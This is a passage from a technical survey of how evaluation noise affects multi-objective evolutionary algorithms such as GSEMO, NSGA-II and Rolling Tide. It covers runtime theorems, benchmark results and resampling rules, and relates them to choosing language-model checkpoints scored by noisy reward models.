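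The bounds depend on $n$, the length of the bit strings that represent candidates. A time of $O(n^2)$ is at most a constant multiple of $n^2$ for large $n$. Researchers call an algorithm efficient if its expected time is polynomial in $n$ and inefficient if it is exponential. For example, at $n=100$, $n^3$ is one million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

### Two test functions

*OneMinMax* has two objectives, the number of ones in a string and the number of zeros. The string 11010000 scores (3, 5). Each extra one means one fewer zero, so no string dominates another and all strings are Pareto-optimal. For strings of length $n$, the front has $n+1$ points, and the algorithm only has to spread its solutions along it.

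*LeadingOnesTrailingZeroes*, or LOTZ, has two objectives to maximize, the number of 1s before the first 0 and the number of 0s after the last 1. For example, 11010000 scores (2, 4), and 11110000 dominates it with (4, 4). The Pareto-optimal strings are a block of 1s followed by a block of 0s, either of which can be empty, so only 9 of the 256 strings of length eight qualify. An algorithm first has to reach the Pareto front and then find the other points on it.

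With exact scores, SEMO, GSEMO and NSGA-II have the same proven upper bounds, $O(n^3)$ evaluations on LOTZ and $O(n^2\log n)$ on OneMinMax. For NSGA-II, these bounds require a population of at least $4(n+1)$, about four times the size of the front. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) proved that, even without noise, NSGA-II's runtime becomes exponential if the population is only as large as the front.

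### How one lucky offspring empties GSEMO's archive

Dang and colleagues gave the first proof that NSGA-II can outperform GSEMO. The proof assumes their all-or-nothing noise, which with probability $p$ adds the same bonus to every objective. The bonus is larger than the range of true scores, so any candidate that receives it appears to dominate every candidate that does not. Both algorithms re-evaluate every member of the population in each generation, without averaging the readings.

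Suppose GSEMO has 20 members and $p=1/4$. One offspring in four gets the bonus, and it then removes every member that did not get one in the same round, on average 15 of the 20. The true quality of those members makes no difference. GSEMO adds at most one member per step, so it needs a long run of steps without such a collapse to rebuild its population. Dang and colleagues show that the expected number of generations to reach $\alpha$ members is at least

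$$\left(1-\tfrac{p}{2}\right)^{-\lfloor(1-p)\alpha\rfloor+1}.$$

At $p=1/4$, this bound is about 20,000 generations for a front of 101 points and $2\times10^{17}$ for one of 401 points. It holds for any objectives whose front needs $\alpha$ members, so an easier problem with the same $\alpha$ would not lower it. In the experiments, GSEMO never covered the front within the time limit. In single runs with 40 bits, it held at most 16 of the 41 points on OneMinMax and 4 on LOTZ.

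### Why one half is the threshold for NSGA-II

NSGA-II sorts $\mu$ parents and $\mu$ offspring together and keeps $\mu$ of them. About $2p\mu$ of these $2\mu$ candidates have the bonus and are sorted into the top layers. If $p$ is below one half, roughly $(1-2p)\mu$ places remain for candidates without the bonus. The search can continue among those candidates if the remaining places are enough to keep every trade-off found so far.

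Crowding distance determines how many places are enough. Candidates with identical scores on both objectives sit next to one another when the algorithm sorts a layer. On each objective, only the two at the ends of such a group have a neighbour with a different score, so at most four members of the group have a positive crowding distance. There are at most $n+1$ different pairs of scores in a layer, so $4(n+1)$ places suffice. The theorem therefore requires

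$$\mu\ge\frac{4(n+1)}{1-2(1+c)p},$$

where $c$ is a small margin for generations in which more candidates than expected get the bonus. For 100 bits and a negligible margin, the population must be about 800 at $p=1/4$, 2,000 at $p=0.4$ and 20,000 at $p=0.49$.

Under this condition, NSGA-II has a chance of order $1/n$ per generation of picking a suitable string and flipping the one bit that improves it. It needs up to $n$ such improvements to reach the LOTZ front and up to $n$ more to fill it, so it takes $O(n^2)$ expected generations. With a population proportional to $n$, this amounts to $O(n^3)$ evaluations, the same order as without noise. On OneMinMax, $O(n\log n)$ generations are enough.

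When $p$ is just above 1/2, slightly more than $\mu$ candidates get the bonus. They fill all $\mu$ places and nearly all of them survive, so survival depends almost entirely on the luck of getting the bonus. Dang and colleagues prove that NSGA-II without crossover needs exponential time on LOTZ when $p$ is between 1/2 and 10/19 and the population size is proportional to $n$.

The figure of 10/19 comes from the proof. Suppose $X$ members are Pareto-optimal. A mutated copy of such a string usually stays Pareto-optimal only if no bit flips, which has probability about $1/e$. Tournaments can at most double the chance that a Pareto-optimal parent reproduces, so the expected number of Pareto-optimal offspring is at most about $2X/e$, or $0.74X$. When $X$ is large, the actual number is almost certainly below $0.9X$. Pareto-optimal parents and offspring together then number less than $1.9X$, and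 only those with the bonus survive. If less than 10/19 of them have it, fewer than $X$ survive. The number of Pareto-optimal members therefore almost never reaches the $n+1$ needed to cover the front.

The experiments used crossover, which the proof leaves out. The table gives NSGA-II's success rate with 40 bits and a population of 369, over 50 runs of at most 640,000 evaluations. In the last four rows, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and again adds the same amount to both objectives.

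| Noise | LOTZ | OneMinMax |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, $p=0.4$ | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus, $p=0.5$ | 0% | 100% |
| Bonus, $p=0.6$ | 0% | 100% |
| Bonus, $p=0.75$ | 100% | 100% |
| Normal, $\sigma=2.5$ | 100% | 100% |
| Normal, $\sigma=5$ | 96% | 70% |
| Normal, $\sigma=10$ | 10% | 4% |
| Normal, $\sigma=20$ | 0% | 0% |

NSGA-II recovers at $p=0.75$, probably because candidates with the bonus then outnumber the places by 1.5 to 1 and have to compete on true quality again. There are no failures on OneMinMax around $p=0.5$. The LOTZ proof depends on mutation moving a string off the Pareto front, which cannot happen on OneMinMax.

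The proof of the threshold at one half relies on a large group of members with undisturbed readings, among which selection works as usual. Normal noise is a harder case because it disturbs every reading, so there is no such group. Scores averaged over a few hundred prompts have errors closer to normal noise than to a rare, huge bonus, but for normal noise there are only experiments and no theorem.

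### Errors that hit all objectives together

In this model, the errors on different objectives are perfectly correlated ($r=1$). If each of the $d$ objectives instead received the bonus independently, an offspring would be certain to dominate every undisturbed member only if it got the bonus on all of them, which has probability $p^d$. Dang and colleagues argue that this probability is still constant when $p$ and $d$ are fixed, so GSEMO's expected time remains exponential.

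However, the constant can be small. With $p=1/4$, it is 1 in 16 for two objectives and about 1 in 1,000 for five, so a short run with five objectives might avoid a full collapse. Shared noise would affect one offspring in four regardless of the number of objectives.

The argument above doesn't settle the matter for NSGA-II, whose proof requires every candidate with the bonus to rank above every candidate without it. A candidate that gets the bonus on helpfulness alone would dominate some candidates without a bonus but not those with better safety scores, so the two groups would mix. Dang and colleagues leave independent noise as an open question, and it still appears to be open in late 2026.

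### SEMO and the cost of re-evaluation

Dinot, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise*, studied SEMO on OneMinMax with a milder kind of noise. With probability $p$, the evaluator scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped. The string 11010000 may then score (4, 4) or (2, 6) instead of (3, 5). One score rises by as much as the other falls, so the errors have a correlation of $r=-1$ and no string ever appears to dominate another. The noise does its damage through apparent ties, because SEMO keeps one member for each pair of scores and a misread newcomer can replace a member whose scores were correct.

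In the first version of the algorithm, SEMO evaluates each string once and stores the reading. It covers the front in $O(n^2\log n)$ expected steps, the same as without noise, if $p$ is at most a small constant times $1/n$. Once SEMO has found the two ends of the front, any missing point near an end has a neighbour in the population. SEMO selects that neighbour with probability at least $1/(n+1)$ and then turns it into the missing string with probability at least one half. It loses a correctly read member only if it misreads the new string, which happens with probability $p$. SEMO therefore gains points faster than it loses them if $p$ is well below $1/(2n)$, which explains the limit on $p$.

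The second version re-evaluates every member in every step and discards the old readings. When the population is nearly complete, this version misreads about $pn$ members per step instead of $p$. A misread member then usually looks identical to a neighbour, because almost every place is taken, and SEMO deletes one of the two. If $k$ points are missing, the chance of creating one of them in a step is of order $k/n$. Gains and losses therefore balance when about $pn^2$ points are missing, up to a constant factor. Dinot and colleagues prove that once $p$ exceeds the order of $\log(n)/n^2$, the time to cover the whole front is super-polynomial (it grows faster than any power of $n$). For 100 bits and ignoring constants, that threshold is a misreading rate of about 0.05%, compared with 1% for the version that stores its readings.

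The result against re-evaluation applies only to replacing an old reading with a new one, which leaves each reading as noisy as before. It does not apply to averaging all the readings of a candidate. The theorem also counts a run as a failure while even one point is missing. At $p=0.1\%$ and $n=100$, $pn^2$ is 10, and a developer might be quite content with 90 of the 101 trade-offs. When the first version succeeds, the population contains a string for every trade-off, but some of the strings may have the wrong scores stored with them.

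Dinot and colleagues doubt that storing readings would work as well when noise changes the score itself, as in Dang and colleagues' model. Such noise can produce a reading that no candidate could reach without it, and they guess that re-evaluation would then be better. For the fixed bonus, a short original argument suggests that storing readings is better. If GSEMO stores its readings, the first offspring with the bonus removes every candidate without it. GSEMO then rejects every offspring without the bonus and compares those with it correctly, because they all received the same amount. It behaves like GSEMO with exact scores, except that it wastes a share $1-p$ of its steps. At $p=1/4$ it therefore takes about four times as long as with exact scores, instead of exponentially long. The argument depends on every bonus being the same size. With normal noise, one exceptionally lucky reading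 could block better candidates for a very long time, so the guess may well be right.

### Ignoring noise with a single objective

Dinot and colleagues attributed SEMO's robustness to the diverse population it keeps. Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found a similar effect without any diversity. They analysed the (1+1) EA, which keeps a single string, mutates it and accepts the offspring if its score is at least as high. The only objective was the number of leading ones in the string.

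If the algorithm re-evaluates the parent at every comparison, earlier work by Sudholt shows that the time is super-polynomial once the noise rate exceeds the order of $\log(n)/n^2$. If it stores the first reading, it can cope with a constant noise rate. When mutation flips one bit and noise flips one bit with probability $q$, Antipov and Doerr bound the expected time by

$$\frac{(1+q)\,n^2}{(1-q)^2}+\frac{3q}{2(1-q)}.$$

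Even if noise affects half of all evaluations, the bound is only about $6n^2$ steps, compared with $n^2$ for $q=0$.

When the algorithm stores the parent's reading, a reading that is too high blocks progress until an offspring truly reaches that score. With this noise, the parent is one bit away from such an offspring, so the wait is at most $n/(1-q)$ steps on average. Each step has a probability of at most $q/n$ of starting a wait. Re-evaluation adds the opposite mistake, a reading that is too low. If noise flips the tenth bit of a parent with 90 leading ones, the parent reads as 9, and almost any offspring can replace it. Near the optimum, most mutations make a string worse, so the algorithm repeatedly loses progress.

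Antipov and Doerr ran both versions 128 times at each problem size $n$ up to 512 bits. In the noisiest setting, noise flipped one bit per evaluation on average. The version that stored its readings found the optimum within $100n^2$ steps in every run except one, which needed about 1.4 times that limit. At 512 bits, the version with re-evaluation averaged less than 10% of the maximum score at that limit.

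This robustness requires mutation to be stronger than noise, so that the algorithm is more likely to find a string whose true score matches the inflated one than to draw another error. Storing readings therefore works well when real improvements are at least as large as the errors and fairly easy to find.

### What a reserve protects and what it costs

NSGA-II tolerates the bonus noise because it has room for candidates that appear dominated. SEMO with stored readings tolerates it because the neighbours of a lost string are still in the population and can recreate it. Results for a single objective also favour larger populations. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves this for maximising the number of ones. In simulations in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026), severe noise slowed small populations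 by several orders of magnitude but large ones far less, and the best population size rose with the noise.

A reserve can be just as important without noise. *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2024) constructs a problem in which only the all-zeros and all-ones strings are Pareto-optimal and each dominates everything else. When GSEMO finds one of them, it deletes the rest of its population and then has to flip all $n$ bits at once to find the other, which takes at least $n^n$ expected evaluations. NSGA-II keeps the second layer and can reach the other optimum in $O(n\log n)$ evaluations with a small fixed population. The reserve has to be diverse here, and the proof uses a version of NSGA-II that removes duplicates.

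Keeping inferior candidates takes up places in the population that good ones might need. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Why Stochastic Population Update Needs an Archive*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied algorithms that let a random share of candidates survive regardless of score. Random survival helps the search cross regions of poor candidates, but it may lose good ones unless the population is large. With a separate archive of the best candidates found, a small population is enough. Large populations also waste evaluations when scores are exact. Opris proved that, on a problem with $\ell$ points on its front, NSGA-II with a population of at least $4\ell$ needs on the order of $\ell n$ evaluations to find even one Pareto-optimal string. For $\ell=\sqrt n$, GSEMO covers the whole front in fewer evaluations than that, by a factor of order $\sqrt n/\log n$.

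Algorithms can also protect good candidates by measuring more carefully before replacing them. In *Closed-Loop Generative Selection*, Fackeldey and Schütte (2026) analysed searches for drug molecules in which developers retrain a generative model on the best candidates it proposes. Their algorithm averages repeated readings before it accepts an improvement, which multiplies the number of readings by a factor proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected. Halving $\Delta$ therefore quadruples the number of readings. Their extension to several objectives scores sets of candidates by hypervolume, the volume of score space that a set dominates, so it doesn't resolve the questions about Pareto dominance that the 2023 papers left open.

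### From bit strings to trained policies

A developer who scores policies for helpfulness, safety and correctness already has too many objectives for the positive theorems about NSGA-II to apply. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that with three or more objectives NSGA-II needs at least exponential time to cover the front of a generalised OneMinMax, even with exact scores and a large population. Sorting a two-objective front by one score also sorts it by the other in reverse, but this no longer holds with three objectives. Crowding distance, which is computed one objective at a time, then becomes a poor guide to which candidates are close together.

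Both 2023 papers also assume fresh noise in each evaluation. If a reward model's persistent error favours one policy, a reserve keeps better rivals available, but more readings from the same model will never show that they are better. Recreating lost candidates is also harder with policies. In OneMinMax, flipping one bit of a neighbouring solution can restore a lost trade-off, but the chance that another training run will reproduce a discarded policy is unknown. Storing the policy's weights usually takes fewer resources than trying to retrain it.

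Searches that evolve language-model agents show that storing a candidate's first score can fail when real improvements are rare. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined eight runs each of two such methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The methods scored each candidate once per task and accepted it if it beat the current one. By these scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers ran every candidate eight times per task, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. Individual selection steps were no better than chance at telling good changes from bad ones, so these searches, unlike the (1+1) EA, rarely found a candidate whose true performance matched the inflated score.

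*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found the same problem in a search over pipelines of small code-writing models. Each generation used 25 problems, so one lucky answer added four percentage points to a pipeline's score. Scores fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs, and the pipeline with the best average did not come from the search with the highest original score.

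## Benchmark experiments: evaluating candidates again

The proofs cover a few simple functions and particular kinds of noise. To study the effects of noise on other problems, researchers run the algorithms on test functions whose Pareto front they can calculate. They add random errors to the exact scores and give the algorithm only the noisy scores. After the run, they calculate the exact scores of the candidates it kept and compare them with the front. A developer can't do this with checkpoints, because nobody has a formula for a checkpoint's true helpfulness.

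Most of the experiments below use one of two public collections of test functions. The ZDT functions have two objectives each, and CEC'09, from a 2009 competition, has ten harder functions with two or three objectives each. A candidate is a list of numbers. Lower scores are better, so a lucky error is negative.

### Distance from the true front

*Generational distance* measures how far the candidates that a search found lie from the true front. *Inverted generational distance* goes the other way and measures how far each point of the front lies from the nearest candidate found. Let $S$ be the true scores of the candidates found, $F$ a sample of points on the true front, and $d$ the straight-line distance from a point to the nearest member of a set. In root-mean-square form,

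$$\mathrm{GD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}d(s,F)^2},\qquad \mathrm{IGD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u\in F}d(u,S)^2}.$$

Zero is the best value for both. In the earlier example of five checkpoints, the true Pareto set was A (8, 2), B (6, 5) and D (2, 8). A search that returns only A has a generational distance of 0, because A is on the front. Its inverted generational distance is 5.3, because B and D are far from A. If a misreading of C (5, 4) removes B and the search returns A, C and D, both distances are 0.8.

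*The Rolling Tide Evolutionary Algorithm* (Fieldsend and Everson, 2015) adds a measure called noise misinformation, the root-mean-square distance between the scores an algorithm reports for its candidates and their true scores. It resembles overstatement but counts errors in both directions.

Fieldsend and Everson use the exact scores to discard any returned candidate that another one dominates, and then calculate the inverted generational distance. A search that returned A, B, C and D would therefore get a perfect 0, even though B is better than C on both objectives. The distance measures whether the search kept the good candidates, but not whether a developer who has only the noisy scores could identify them.

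### How much damage noise does

In *An investigation on noisy environments in evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Goh, Chiam and Tan (2006) ran a standard algorithm on five test problems. Low noise improved the result on some of them, but as noise increased, the algorithm degenerated into random search. In *Handling Noise in Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Goh and Tan (2009) also report that performance falls quickly as noise rises. They expect standard algorithms to have trouble finding the non-dominated candidates, let alone a diverse set of them.

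Fieldsend and Everson tested NSGA-II and three other elitist algorithms on the ten CEC'09 problems, with 30 runs of 300,000 evaluations each. They added independent normal errors to each objective, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The largest is about equal to the width of the Pareto front. Even at $\sigma=0.01$, the algorithms that had come close to the front with exact scores did worse. However, SPEA2, another elitist algorithm, improved on one problem at $\sigma=0.1$, and a similar effect appeared on a second problem at $\sigma=0.01$. Fieldsend and Everson conjecture that a little noise keeps the population more diverse, which might also explain the improvements that Goh and colleagues saw.

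The surviving candidates' scores became less accurate during the search. With $m$ objectives, unselected readings should have a noise misinformation of $\sqrt m\,\sigma$. All four algorithms started near that value and soon rose above it. Each selection favors candidates with lucky readings, an effect known as the winner's curse, and the search makes thousands of selections. The apparent front therefore moves forward both when the algorithm finds better candidates and when it draws luckier readings, and luck can quickly become the main cause.

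Removing elitism, the apparent culprit, helps on only some noisy problems. In *Accumulative Sampling for Noisy Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2011), Park and Ryu compared NSGA-II with two non-elitist versions on five ZDT problems. When the noise was 10% of the front's range, ordinary NSGA-II was the worst of the three on ZDT1, ZDT2 and ZDT3. But on ZDT4 and ZDT6 it was much better than both non-elitist versions at every noise level shown. The alternative is to keep the elite and evaluate it again.

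### Rules for taking more readings

Rakshit and colleagues distinguish static rules, which give every candidate the same number of readings, from dynamic rules, which give some candidates more than others. A dynamic rule can be one-shot, fixing the number when the candidate is created, or sequential, checking again later whether the candidate needs more.

Budszuhn and colleagues write several rules in a common form. If candidate $i$ has had $n_i$ readings and the maximum is $N$, the algorithm takes another reading while

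$$n_i<\nu_i N.$$

The rules differ in the fraction $\nu_i$.

| Rule | Fraction $\nu_i$ | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Static | $1$ | |
| Time-based | $g/G$ | $g$ is the current generation and $G$ the last |
| Rank-based | $1-\dfrac{r_i-1}{R-1}$ | $r_i$ is the candidate's layer in non-dominated sorting and $R$ the number of layers |
| Domination-strength | $\dfrac{s_i}{\max_j s_j}$ | $s_i$ is the share of the population that the candidate dominates |

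If no candidate dominates any other, the domination-strength rule gives all of them the maximum.

In the NSGA-II example with six checkpoints and a maximum of ten readings per checkpoint, the rank-based rule gives ten readings each to A, B, C and D, five to E and only the initial one to F. The domination-strength rule gives ten each to B and C, which both dominate two others, and five each to D and E, which both dominate one. A dominates no other checkpoint, so it gets only its initial reading, even though it is at the end of the front, where NSGA-II is most likely to preserve an inflated reading.

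None of these rules depends on how noisy the readings are. Standard-error resampling does. It estimates the spread of a candidate's readings and continues until their average is precise enough:

$$\text{take another reading while}\quad \frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}>\text{threshold},\qquad \hat\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{n_i-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n_i}(y_{i,r}-\bar y_i)^2.$$

With a threshold of 2 points, a candidate needs nine readings if its spread is 6 points and thirty-six if its spread is 12. With several objectives, the developer has to combine their standard errors into one number, for example by taking the largest. The rule doesn't depend on rank, so a clearly inferior checkpoint gets as many readings as a contender with the same spread.

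A confidence-based rule depends on the gap between candidates as well as the noise. In *Evolutionary Optimisation of Multi-objective Problems using Confidence-based Dynamic Re-Sampling*, Moore, Syberfeldt and colleagues (2010) take more readings until the likelihood of selecting the correct candidate reaches a chosen level. They tested the method on the ZDT problems and on simulations of two production lines, one for aircraft engine components and one for camshafts, and found it competitive with other ways of handling noise.

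A calculation for one objective shows how many readings such a rule can require. Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 3 points and the averages of two checkpoints differ by 2 points. A one-sided 95% confidence level then requires 13 readings of each checkpoint. If the averages differ by 1 point, it requires 49. Two equally good checkpoints might never reach the required level, so the user also sets a maximum number of readings. Reaching that maximum suggests that the choice between the two hardly matters on that objective.

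### Averaging for as long as a candidate survives

Park and Ryu's *accumulative sampling* takes two readings of each new candidate. In every generation, it takes two more of each archive member and averages all of that member's readings. Candidates that leave the archive get no more, so the number of readings depends on how long a candidate stays in the archive and is not calculated in advance.

Suppose a candidate enters the archive because its first reading is 6 points too high. After five more unbiased readings, its average is expected to be only 1 point too high, so it will probably lose its place if its true quality doesn't justify keeping it. A good member is also fairly safe from one unlucky reading, because averaging that reading with the earlier ones reduces its effect.

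In a typical run on ZDT1 with 10% noise, ordinary NSGA-II's stored scores became much less accurate during the first 25 generations. From the start, it replaced almost none of its archive because new solutions could not beat the inflated scores of those already there. With accumulative sampling added to NSGA-II, archive members had been evaluated five to eight times on average after about generation 50, and the error did not grow. Park and Ryu's full algorithm, which also changes the ranking and the choice of parents, had the smallest errors and continued to replace about a fifth of its archive in each generation.

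In Park and Ryu's method, a candidate removed from the archive is usually lost. This matters because a newcomer with lucky readings can push out a good member before further readings show that the newcomer is worse. *Efficiently Identifying Pareto Solutions when Objective Values Change*, also by Fieldsend and Everson, deals with this problem. A rejected candidate may later deserve its place again simply because a rival's estimate has fallen.

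### The Rolling Tide algorithm

Rolling Tide combines accumulative sampling with a reserve that never deletes anything. In Fieldsend and Everson's main experiments, it worked as follows:

1. Evaluate 100 random candidates once each. Put those that appear non-dominated in the archive and the rest in the reserve.
2. Draw two archive members at random, combine them with probability 0.8, mutate the result and evaluate it once.
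3. If no archive member appears to dominate the new candidate, add it to the archive and move any members that it appears to dominate to the reserve. Otherwise, put the new candidate in the reserve.
4. Find the archive member with the fewest readings, take one more and recalculate its average.
5. Check whether that member still belongs in the archive, whether it now dominates other members, and whether any candidate in the reserve should return.
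6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until 95% of the evaluations are gone. Spend the rest on steps 4 and 5 alone.

Suppose the true values of B are (6, 5) and those of C are (5, 4). If the first reading of C is (7, 6), C enters the archive and B moves to the reserve, whereas GSEMO would delete B at this point. If the second reading of C is correct, its average falls to (6, 5), which equals B's score, so B returns to the archive. After a third reading, also correct, C averages about (5.7, 4.7), and B dominates it.

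Comparing every candidate in the reserve with the archive after each reading would be slow, so for each member of the reserve, the algorithm stores the name of one candidate that dominates it. The algorithm rechecks the member only when that candidate's score changes, which results in an average of three or four checks per reading.

Fieldsend and Everson compared Rolling Tide with eight other algorithms. The table covers six of the nine algorithms and shows the percentage of the run during which each had the lowest median inverted generational distance, averaged over the ten problems.

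| Algorithm | Exact scores | $\sigma=0.01$ | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Tide | 10 | 46 | 73 | 56 |
| Park and Ryu's algorithm | 6 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Confidence-based resampling | 8 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Goh and Tan's algorithm | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| SPEA2 | 53 | 45 | 1 | 6 |
| NSGA-II | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm in the fourth row comes from *An Investigation on Noisy Environments in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2007). It evaluates each candidate once and is designed to limit the effects of noise in other ways, such as by learning useful mutation directions early in the run.

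Repeated readings use up evaluations that could have gone to new candidates. They are wasted when scores are exact, and in that case SPEA2 led for about half the run. SPEA2 and Rolling Tide were level at $\sigma=0.01$, and Rolling Tide had a clear lead only at the two higher noise levels. Park and Ryu's algorithm reported more accurate scores for its archive at $\sigma=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, although Rolling Tide usually found better candidates.

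The inventors ran these tests themselves. Budszuhn and colleagues found a smaller advantage. They gave each method 5,000 evaluations for tuning its settings and then 50,000 for the search. Under normal noise, Rolling Tide had the best result in 609 comparisons. The dynamic rules described above, used within NSGA-II and counted as a group, were best in 542, and static rules were best in 280. A bootstrap-based rule came second.

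The ranking of the rules changed completely when the noise was skewed so that a reading could be much too bad but only slightly too good. Static rules then won 1,614 comparisons, Rolling Tide 617 and the dynamic rules 175, and taking only one reading was usually best. No reading in these tests could overrate a candidate by more than one standard deviation, and readings close to that limit were common. A better new candidate therefore had a good chance of getting a similarly favourable error and replacing an overrated one. Under normal noise, errors have no upper limit, and an exceptionally favourable one may go unmatched for thousands of evaluations. Before committing to repeated readings, a developer should therefore check whether large errors in a candidate's favour occur.

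### How many readings the elite needs

Rolling Tide takes one repeated reading for each new candidate. Fieldsend, in *Elite Accumulative Sampling Strategies for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2015), asked whether that is the right balance. He compared four regimes:

- *Fixed rate.* Each new candidate is followed by one more reading of the archive member with the fewest readings.
- *Rising rate.* The number of repeated readings per new candidate goes up by one whenever the front appears to have retreated.
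- *Rising minimum.* Every archive member must have at least $k$ readings before the search continues, and $k$ goes up by one whenever the front appears to have retreated.
- *Rising average.* The algorithm takes extra readings whenever the average number per archive member is no higher than its average over all previous steps.

To detect a retreat, the algorithm compares the current archive with the archive from at least 100 steps earlier, using the scores estimated at each time. It calculates how far each set would have to shift to dominate the other. If the older set needs the smaller shift, the front has moved backwards. The members' true scores have not fallen, and the algorithm deletes members only when they look dominated. A retreat therefore means that new readings have corrected earlier overestimates and the search has not found enough real improvements to make up for them.

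Fieldsend tested all four regimes on the ten CEC'09 problems with $\sigma=0.01$, 0.1, 1 and 10, using 30 runs of 300,000 evaluations for each combination. New candidates came from differential evolution, which adds a multiple of the difference between two population members to a third. He measured generational and inverted generational distance every 500 evaluations and ranked the regimes each time.

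At low noise, the fixed rate was usually sufficient. In the first 10% of the run, it ranked first or second about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a regime picked at random. Its advantage disappeared between $\sigma=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$. At the two highest noise levels, the rising minimum ranked first or second on inverted generational distance about 90% of the time in the last 10% of the run. The rising rate tended to be the worst regime except at $\sigma=10$.

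The fixed rate fails at high noise because the archive's membership changes too quickly. Suppose the archive members have accurate averages and the noise is ten times as wide as the front. With two objectives, almost any newcomer whose errors are favourable on both will appear to dominate the entire archive, which happens to roughly one newcomer in four if the errors are independent. The newcomer has only one reading, so the average number of readings in the archive drops sharply. Its next readings show that it is worse than it seemed, and the old members return until another newcomer has similarly favourable errors. In Fieldsend's example run, the average jumped repeatedly between 2 and 15 readings within a few iterations. The search kept repeating readings without building up a well-measured elite.

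The rising minimum deals with this directly. If $k$ is 10, a newcomer with one overly favourable reading gets nine more before the algorithm creates another candidate, unless the newcomer loses its place first. Once every member has ten readings, the algorithm goes back to one repeated reading per new candidate. Under the rising rate, by contrast, each retreat permanently increases the number of repeated readings, so the search eventually spends most of its budget on old candidates. The rising average also steadied the archive, but at high noise the number of readings levelled off.

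Fieldsend's search population held 100 candidates, sometimes ten times as many as the archive, but the search still regularly discarded good candidates that later readings would have restored. He had to keep a separate record of every candidate and return the wrongly discarded ones to the population.

The right balance between new candidates and repeated readings will be different for trained policies. In these benchmarks, each takes one evaluation. With trained policies, a new checkpoint requires further training, whereas a repeated reading may need only a few hundred more answers. One repeated reading per new checkpoint is therefore probably too few, even at low noise.

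### Why re-evaluation helped here

These results are compatible with Dinot and colleagues' proof that re-evaluation can make SEMO extremely slow, because their algorithm replaces old readings with new ones. Accumulative sampling and Rolling Tide average all the readings, so one mistake has little effect on a member that already has 50.

That is only part of the explanation, because Park and Ryu also tested replacement, which they call forgetting, and it worked well. Their ordinary NSGA-II took four readings of each new candidate and stored the average. In every generation, the forgetting version took two readings of each new candidate and two new readings of each archive member to replace the old ones. Both versions used the same number of readings per generation. Each score in the forgetting version was based on half as many readings, but it beat ordinary NSGA-II and both non-elitist versions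 on almost every measure.

The type of noise probably explains the rest. In Dinot and colleagues' model, errors create apparent ties but never apparent dominance, so re-evaluation has no elites with inflated scores to find. Normally distributed noise regularly produces such elites, and Park and Ryu's results fit Dinot and colleagues' guess that re-evaluation would be better when noise changes the score itself. The benchmarks are also less strict than the theorem, because one gap in a long front barely changes an average distance.

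Averaging did not always beat replacement. Adding accumulative sampling to NSGA-II gave a lower generational distance than forgetting in 11 of Park and Ryu's 15 combinations of problem and noise level. On their hypervolume measure, forgetting did better in 8 of the 15, including all five at the lowest noise level. It also did better in every comparison on ZDT6. The experiments support measuring the elite again much more strongly than they support any one way of combining the readings.

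### What counts as a new reading of a policy

All these methods need a new error at each evaluation, and Fieldsend and Everson explicitly assume that the errors are independent. Rerunning a deterministic reward model on the same stored answers repeats the same errors, so the average does not change.

Worse, the resampling rules would count the repeated readings as evidence. Identical readings have a spread of zero, so the standard-error rule would stop after the second one and report a standard error of zero. A confidence-based rule that estimated the noise from those readings would assign full confidence to its choice. Fieldsend's test would not trigger more readings either, because the apparent front would never retreat.

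To get a new error, the developer has to redraw something that contributed to the old one.

| What the developer redraws | Error that averaging reduces | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | All of it |
| The policy's answers to the same prompts | Luck in sampling the answers | Choice of prompts, and the reward model's persistent errors |
| The prompts, with new answers | Luck in both the prompts and the answers | The reward model's persistent errors |
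| The raters or reward models | Errors peculiar to each of them | Errors that they share, and luck in the prompts and answers |

New answers help only if the policy generates them with some randomness, because a policy that always picks its most likely next word will normally give the same answer again. New prompts should come from the same range of uses as the old ones. Otherwise, the developer would measure a different quality.

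Sampling the elite more often also makes checkpoints' averages harder to compare, because they cover different prompts. An established checkpoint may have answered 2,000 prompts when a newcomer has answered 200, and its average may be lower only because the other 1,800 were harder. If all checkpoints receive the prompts in the same order, the developer can compare any two on the prompts that both have answered. When their errors on the same prompts have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference between their averages over $n$ prompts is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of prompts needed for a given precision, compared with uncorrelated errors.

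Accumulative sampling can make a score with a persistent error look reliable. If a reward model adds 3 points to the helpfulness score of a wordy checkpoint, that checkpoint is likely to stay in the archive and be scored more often than others, and its average converges to a value 3 points too high. New human raters, or a reward model trained on different comparisons, may reduce the error if they don't also overrate long answers.

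## Benchmark experiments: dominance rules that allow for noise

Repeated readings make scores more accurate, but ordinary dominance still treats every difference between them as real. A checkpoint that leads another by 0.1 points on both helpfulness and safety eliminates it, just as one that leads by 10 points would. Some researchers have therefore changed the rule so that one candidate dominates another only if the readings provide enough evidence that it is better. Without that evidence, the two count as incomparable and both can stay. The figures in the checkpoint examples below are original calculations.

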